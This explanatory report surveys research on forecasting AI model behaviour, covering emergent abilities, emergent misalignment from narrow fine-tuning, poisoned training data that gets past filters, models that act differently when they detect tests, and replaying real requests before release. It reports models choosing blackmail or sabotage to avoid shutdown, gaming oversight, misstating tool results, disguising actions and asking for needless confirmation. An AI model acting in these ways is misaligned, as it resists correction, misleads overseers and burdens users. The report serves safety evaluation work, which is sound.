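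Schwarzer and Niekum ran a harder test, using real user prompts labelled "toxic" to forecast the highest probability, on any one prompt, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, 250 test prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. The second set was only eight times as large as the first, so even a short extrapolation can produce a large error.

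They also explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, while theirs were too low. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast. The forecast can be too low if the scores thin out more slowly than the line assumes, or if the field contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, a particularly risky kind made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 would usually contain none and a field set of 891 would usually contain at least one. No line fitted to the common prompts' scores could have predicted the effect of the rare ones.

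For this reason, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They retrain it until a line fitted to scores from a small test set correctly predicts the highest scores in a larger one, while discouraging changes that would make the model riskier. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they retrained had 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the method works on leading models.

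Training a model to improve its own risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The password score was based only on the first word or part-word of each reply, so the model could have improved it by revealing the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word, while the retrained model revealed it in none.

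## Predicting how a new model version will behave

Developers often replace their models, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how much of the evidence about the old version applies to the new one. That depends on what the developers changed. A larger model trained in much the same way is usually better at most things, and past trends partly predict by how much. Extra training on a narrow set of examples can change behaviour that has no obvious connection with those examples, and past trends are little help in predicting such changes.

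### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A language model writes one token at a time, and its loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss falls very regularly as developers use more computing power for training, a pattern called a scaling law. Scores on particular tasks can be less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. On simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it.

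Test scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise in a larger model. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing without the major design changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If the score counts only tasks with no mistakes, the success rate is pᴸ. For a task of 20 steps:

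| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. With a 0.80 chance of success at each step, the model completes about one task in 87, so a test with 50 tasks has a 56% chance of recording no successes, which would make the ability look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two measures, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. They then took tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump and rescored it by the probability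 it gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

### Why a smooth curve can still surprise people

Suppose the mountain-rescue service asks an AI agent to plan a search in 20 steps, and a single mistake makes the plan unusable. The service cares about the share of usable plans, shown in the right-hand column of the table. Raising the success rate per step by only four percentage points, from 0.95 to 0.99, more than doubles that share.

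Small forecasting errors grow in the same way. If the engineers predict an accuracy of 0.97 per step and are right to within 0.01, the success rate could be from 44 to 67%. People may also change how they use the agent. A coordinator who gets a good plan a third of the time will check every plan, but she may stop checking once 82% of plans are good, even though nearly one in five will still contain a mistake.

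The formula is rough because real steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model with an average accuracy of 0.95 per step makes all its mistakes on a twentieth of the tasks, it completes 95% of them rather than the 36% calculated from the formula. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors raises its accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95 and triples its success rate. Testers should measure both accuracy per step and success on whole tasks for several existing versions to see how the two are related, instead of calculating one from the other.

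### Where the dispute stands

The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest, since Wei and colleagues had already conceded that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. They had also found that loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer.

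Later evidence supports that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. Performance started to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures, including the one that had removed LaMDA's jumps. A developer could watch for that level of loss in a new model to predict when an ability will appear, but only if some earlier model has already acquired that ability.

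Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, dispute both accounts. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, starting from hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The two groups were still distinct under a continuous measure of error. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful models first appeared, well before most models succeeded.

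They found a similar split in copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its upper layer to random values 80 times and trained each resulting copy further. When a tenth of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, some copies scored near zero on such questions, and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy of a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher. Most failures came from not answering in the required format, so this is weak evidence about harder abilities in leading models, which nobody can afford to train 80 times.

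If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecast for a single expensive training run has to be a probability. Suppose 30% of runs at the current size learn a skill, and 60% at the next size do. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing the skill appear (0.7 × 0.6), a 12% chance of seeing it vanish (0.3 × 0.4), and a 46% chance of seeing no change. Whatever the outcome, two runs are too few to show the steady rise from 30% to 60%.

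Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October. The disagreement is partly about whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong measure but rises steadily on a finer one, a question raised in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A forecaster can leave the definition unsettled because she only needs to know whether any measurement on the existing models would have given a warning. For many of the abilities in the 2022 collection, at least one measurement would have done so.

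### Extending a trend

A forecast from compute starts with a continuous measure taken on several versions. Engineers can use the loss per step, −log p, which makes the success rate on a 20-step task e^(−20 × loss). Suppose they have three versions of the planning agent, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and the loss halves each time. They extend the pattern by one more halving:

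| Training compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 0.028 | 0.97 | 57% |

If progress slows and the loss falls by only a quarter, to 0.042, the new version will complete 43% of the tasks. The engineers should publish that range along with the central figure.

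The trend also applies only when nothing but the compute changes. Wei and colleagues point out that a model trained on better data may acquire an ability at a smaller size. Developers also train models further after the stage that scaling laws describe, and changing that later training can change a score substantially with little extra compute.

When an ability shows no trend because every existing version scores zero, fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, may bring it out early. Engineers could fine-tune small models of several sizes on the task and note the smallest that learns it, which would suggest that a larger model may soon manage the task without fine-tuning. The two sizes can be far apart. In Wei and colleagues' survey, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt, while fine-tuning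 models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million. The written steps probably account for much of that gap, so engineers can't use it to predict how large a model must be to manage a task without fine-tuning.

An effect seen in small models can even reverse in larger ones. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the method to work on smaller models of a different design. If a fine-tuned small model shows an ability, that is therefore a reason to test the next version carefully for it, but a small model's failure is only weak evidence that the next version will lack the ability.

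### Predicting one benchmark from others

Once a new version exists, a few of its benchmark scores help to predict the rest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the differences between models. The first tracks general capability, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The second separates models that do relatively well at coding and long documents from those that do relatively well at competition mathematics and web search.

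The program predicts a model's missing score from the model's overall level, the benchmark's difficulty and a correction based on those two numbers. To simulate a new release, for each of 27 models, the program was trained only on models released earlier and then given a few of the new model's scores.

| Scores known for the new model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
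| 10 | 2.57 |

Part of the improvement in the table comes from the calculation itself, which counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. The models in the collection have 31 scores on average. For a model with 31, revealing ten adds ten zeros, so the median is the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors. In a separate test, the researchers hid half of every model's scores and measured the error only on the hidden ones. The median error was 4.6 points, even though about 15 scores per model remained visible. That test included older and weaker models, which are harder to predict, so its median isn't strictly comparable with the table's 2.57. Even so, the typical error with ten known scores is probably closer to 4 or 5 points than to 2.57.

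An error of that size is acceptable for some decisions. When two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time. The program can also estimate how reliable each prediction is, and the fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. Its predictions are least accurate for models whose pattern of strengths is unlike any in the collection. These are likely to include versions built in a new way, which are the ones people most want forecasts for.

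Field performance is harder to predict than benchmark scores. The program learns how two benchmarks are related from older models that have scores on both. Hardly anyone has measured how often those models succeeded in, say, a rescue service's daily work, so the table has no column for field performance and the program cannot learn how it relates to benchmark scores. Benchmarks, with their easily graded tasks, also resemble one another more than they resemble actual use. Field performance depends on which requests people make, and those may change when a better model arrives.

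Forecasts of benchmark scores cannot reveal a new kind of misbehaviour that no benchmark measures. Running recorded requests through the new version can reveal some of this misbehaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads a model to act more broadly against what its developers and users intend.

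Owain Evans, who led the team, described its controls in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, so further training on code in general wasn't the cause. The effect also essentially disappeared when the requests gave a reason for wanting insecure code, so the insecure code alone wasn't the cause either. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model whose safeguards had been removed, so a test of only harmful requests might have missed the change.

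One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its training text. Examples of someone quietly handing over dangerous code make a malicious character more likely, and that character then appears elsewhere. The control in which the code was requested for a stated reason fits this account, since a teacher who writes faulty code for a lesson isn't malicious. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to internal features that correspond to such characters. They also used reinforcement learning to produce the effect in models that reason step by step.

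The size of the effect is disputed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three families of models, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, and notes that experts surveyed before the original publication had found the result highly unexpected. A commenter on the LessWrong post about that work objects that the most dramatic figures depend on test questions chosen to resemble the training data. By the commenter's account, the original team's cleanest replication, on Qwen2.5, found only 4 to 5% misaligned answers, and the later work found 6% on the same kind of test. Even 6% would be a serious forecasting error if the developer expected none, and a test of 20 questions would miss the change 29% of the time (0.94²⁰).

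### Screening the data is not enough

Developers can try to prevent this by removing harmful examples before training, but a clean screening result doesn't guarantee a safe model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had a Claude model write training data for a small research model and practise against a screening program similar to those that Anthropic uses. After enough attempts, the data passed the screening and still made the small model misaligned. This was a worst case because the data were optimised to get past the filter, and Anthropic also uses other defences.

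Ordinary-looking data can have the same effect without an adversary. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training models to state a false fact. Training text that instructed the models to state the fact made them more misaligned than text that described a world in which it was true. The researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the two data sets, and content filters missed the problem. Checking whether a model had learned the false fact didn't reveal the problem either, because both kinds of training taught it. Standard benchmarks run after training could still detect the misalignment, because it was broad.

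The effect of a training example also depends on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found examples that had almost no effect alone but caused misbehaviour in certain circumstances once the researchers added clean, contrasting ones. A developer who approves each batch of data separately can't rule out such misbehaviour, and a benchmark that never creates those circumstances will miss it.

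Removing the visible examples of a behaviour from the training data does not reliably remove the behaviour. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two faults in a version of Gemini, confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the faults, but deleting the prompts did not. A change of teacher therefore belongs in the record of changes between versions, even if the prompts are identical.

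Forecasts from training data are improving. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts misalignment before training and uses the prediction to choose which examples to drop. It was compared with three other approaches on UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. It gave the least misalignment on three of the four models tested and tied for the least on the fourth. Such a forecast can help developers reduce misalignment before an expensive training run, but they still have to test the resulting model.

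### Training that improves only the test

The obvious way to fix a fault found in testing is to train on similar cases. Anthropic tried this after some of its Claude models chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in three such dilemmas.

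| Further training | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more of its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows are equally good by this test. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour in automated audits, which used situations unlike the training data. The model trained on advice did better in an audit, even though its training included no case where the AI itself had to act. Kutasov and colleagues consider the direct method risky because it removes the sign of a fault but may leave the fault itself.

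Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiments are better evidence of the cause than this comparison.

Other indirect training also carried over. In one experiment, documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and gains of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Without the step in which a model revised the advice to fit those principles, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%.

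Training against a test doesn't always fail in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits and on larger models. A fix that suits only one benchmark may be less likely to succeed when several must improve together. In both studies, the researchers could tell broad improvements from narrow ones only because they had held back some tests.

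The search drone's engineers face the same choice over their model's poor performance around 70 metres. Adding 5,000 training photographs taken at 70 metres will raise the score there. But to learn whether they have fixed the cause, they need to test the model with heights, slopes and cameras that they used neither to train it nor to choose the fix. If the score at 70 metres rises to 93% but the model is still weak at 50 metres over snow, they have fixed only one symptom.

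### What to retest after an update

The evidence above suggests choosing tests according to what the developers changed, with a core set that they repeat every time.

| Change | Why old results may not hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new random seed | Equal scores can hide different behaviour | The core set, including conditions absent from training |
| More compute or a larger model | Abilities may cross a practical threshold | Long tasks, and tasks that every earlier version failed |
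| Fine-tuning on a narrow subject | Effects can spread to unrelated behaviour | Subjects and situations far from the new data |
| A fix for a known fault | Training may have improved only the test | New cases of the fault, and separate audits |
| New source of training answers | Traits of the teacher may carry over | Known faults of the teacher, and general behaviour |
| Compression or new surrounding software | The model's input or output may change | The whole product, on the equipment people use |

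The core set should test the stated claim under each important condition, and include the faults found in earlier versions and a sample of ordinary requests. Runs without failures on the old version don't count towards an upper limit on the rate of rare failures in the new one, so testers have to repeat those runs too. Whenever a result from the independent test set leads to a change in the model, those cases become part of development, and testers need to replace them.

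Both versions should answer the same questions so that testers can see which answers changed. Suppose the rescue service's old assistant gave acceptable answers to 288 of 320 questions (90%) and the new one to 291 (91%). The new version answers 18 questions that the old one got wrong and fails 15 that the old one got right. McNemar's statistic is (18 − 15)² / 33 = 0.27, so there is no sign of an overall difference. The instructors should still read the 15 new failures. If 11 of them concern wind limits for flying, the update has made the assistant worse on an important topic, and the service could keep the old version until the developers find out why.

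Kutasov and colleagues describe fixing a fault by forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing it with small experiments, checking the remedy on a held-out evaluation, and then watching the full training run for unexpected effects as well as expected ones. The same routine suits updates in general. Testers can learn more from the last step if they write down a forecast for each condition before they run the new version. If they expected 90% on dry nights and 60% on rainy ones but got 91% and 38%, they know at once that they misunderstood how the model handles rain and can spend the rest of the budget there.

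Customers often have less information about what changed. A company that rents a language model over the internet may learn only that the supplier has changed it, not what data, teacher model or fixes the supplier used. The company then can't choose tests based on the cause of the change, so it should repeat the core set and a broad audit each time and, if the supplier allows it, stay on the old version until it has the results.

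## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real use

A retest of an updated model is a good guide only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect, or its tendency to state, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test understates the faults that users will encounter, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

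Suppose the rescue service's assistant gives dangerous answers to 1% of the questions it classifies as real and 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 90% of the instructors' test questions as tests, but only 5% of the volunteers' questions. The instructors will measure a dangerous-answer rate of 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%, while the volunteers will get dangerous answers to 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.96% of their questions.

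The size of this gap depends on whether the model can detect the difference and whether it then acts on it. A model may detect the difference, or act on it, without mentioning the test.

### Recognising a test

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

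Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 newer models, which scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each commercial family, the latest model scored highest. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. This interpretation assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

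Making a test look more realistic may do little to stop a model from recognising it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. An agent in a convincing office full of invented emails may still recognise the test if its job there makes no sense.

### Saying so

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers search this text for remarks about being in a test. OpenAI found such remarks in 2% of alignment tests early in one stage of training o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and in 20.6% late in that stage, although it included no alignment training. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

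OpenAI also tracks a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Reviewers also confirmed metagaming in real use, in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

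A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is only weak evidence that it is unaware of the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between a late stage of o3's training and its release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the later training had given the model better reasons for behaving well or had taught it to leave its reasoning about the test unwritten.

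### Acting on it

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. OpenAI reports that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which adjusting models' internal signals of awareness changed their safety-related behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

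Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found 5,000 internal units that were unusually active or unusually quiet while a model wrote about being in a test, and held those units at their ordinary values. Remarks about being tested almost vanished. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10% of that fall. About half was a direct effect of changing the units, which also make the model more likely to refuse. An experiment that suppresses "awareness" and then finds worse behaviour may therefore also have suppressed some of the model's caution.

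A model can also behave differently in tests than in use when its reasoning contains no detected mention of testing. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in test-like settings. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning. The gap between test and use was still 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 points in a smaller one. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that such a gap can exist, but not that it is common.

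Test awareness can shift behaviour in either direction, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the request as a test of its abilities than as a test of its limits.

Some outside evaluators have stopped drawing conclusions from their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, found more such remarks than in the previous model. According to Transformer, an AI newsletter, Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

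### Deployment simulation step by step

One response is to stop inventing tests and use recorded requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. In a deployment simulation, a new model answers recorded real requests, and its answers serve as a forecast of how it will behave after release. The procedure has six steps:

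1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write grading instructions for each fault, old or new, and freeze them. The grader is another language model.
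5. Use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast for each fault.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and score the forecasts.

The sample has the same mix of requests as recent use, so the forecast needs no weights. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which requests might cause trouble.

If the rescue service sampled 2,000 recorded questions and its new assistant quoted a withdrawn rule in 12 of the answers, the forecast would be 0.6%. For rare faults the count may be zero, which would make it impossible to say by what factor a forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a case to the count and one to the total:

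forecast = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

K is the number of flagged replies and N is the number of replies. If none of 200,000 replies are flagged, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those.

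The graders looked for 20 faults: 11 kinds of forbidden content and 9 kinds of misalignment, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts the day before or around its launch in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release.

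### What the forecasts got right

The table gives seven of the 20 faults, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
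| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row. False statements about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Among faults whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases. For forbidden content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

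That comparison is small and slightly unfair to the difficult prompts. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change and was marked wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. However, the simulation gave a usable signal about extremist content, where the difficult prompts gave none.

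In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some faults are hundreds of times as common as others in every version. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error, a factor of 1.5, is more informative. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean an actual rate of about 7 to 15.

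Williams and colleagues also found that the audit in the third step would have caught calculator hacking before release. In this behaviour, which GPT-5.1 introduced, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment they know of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result gives little evidence of how well the audit would find a rarer fault.

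### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had registered a test of this, which scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K faults in N replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

On this measure, where lower is better, the simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rates on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The measure gives most weight to common faults, and without fabricated facts the simulation would have had the better average. The registered old rate for fabricated facts contained a copying error, 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. Before the researchers corrected it, the simulation had the better average, though not significantly.

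They also found that the simulation did better than the old rates on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, using the old rates means assuming no change, which is bound to do badly on faults chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be.

The simulation gave better estimates than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 faults (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues fixed an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat the result as confirmed.

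The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, which would have led a developer who relied on it to believe the problem was nearly solved. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and about three times GPT-5.2's rate.

### Environment or requests

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real service or because users' requests have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on requests that people had already sent it. Any difference between the replayed replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the replay environment. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so if it differs from the replayed replies, the change in requests must be the cause.

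The same calculation works for the rescue service. Suppose it forecast a rate of 0.6% for withdrawn rules, and the actual rate is 1.8%. The service replays the questions that volunteers asked after the update and gets 0.9%. Leaving chance aside, the change in questions accounts for a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 1.8 / 0.9 = 2, which multiply to give the full error of 3. The environments may have differed because the replay searched a tidied copy of the documents, without the old manuals that the live assistant can still find. If one factor had been above 1 and the other below, they would have partly cancelled, and a good forecast could have hidden two faults in the method.

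For GPT-5.4, the largest errors arose mainly because the replay environment differed from the real service. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed that software, but later forecasts are needed to check whether the fix worked.

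Developers can check the environment before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, since they already know its real fault rates. Changes in requests are harder to anticipate. The typical fault's rate varied more from week to week for a single model than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would probably have been better.

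### Whether a replay looks like a test

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation avoids evaluation awareness. They had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations. For ordinary tests, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and alignment scenarios, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100% across groups. GPT-5.2 often recognised these tests by their format, such as an exam-style question.

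Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62 to 76% of runs in the alignment tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8% of those runs. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

This was an easy version of the check because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an old model's conversation, and the mismatch might be noticeable. Li and colleagues found that a transcript keeps traces of the model that wrote it even after another model has rewritten up to the last nine messages. The identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. They didn't show that a model would mistake such a mixed transcript for a test, but a developer could find out by repeating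 OpenAI's check with the new model on the old model's conversations.

Unexpected events within a conversation can also make a model suspect it is being tested. One commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated runs.

### Simulating an agent's tools

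Replay is harder for agents because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network. By the time of the replay, the files may have changed or a website may be down. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, the second model writes what the file system would have returned. To make its answers realistic, Williams and colleagues gave it four sources:

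- the original run, so that an identical request can get an identical answer, including any errors;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands;
- a searchable collection of past requests to tools and the responses;
- read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

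A better judge might still find differences. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and both were based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The sample also included only runs with the full state of the code available. A more useful sign is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use, just about within the margins of error.

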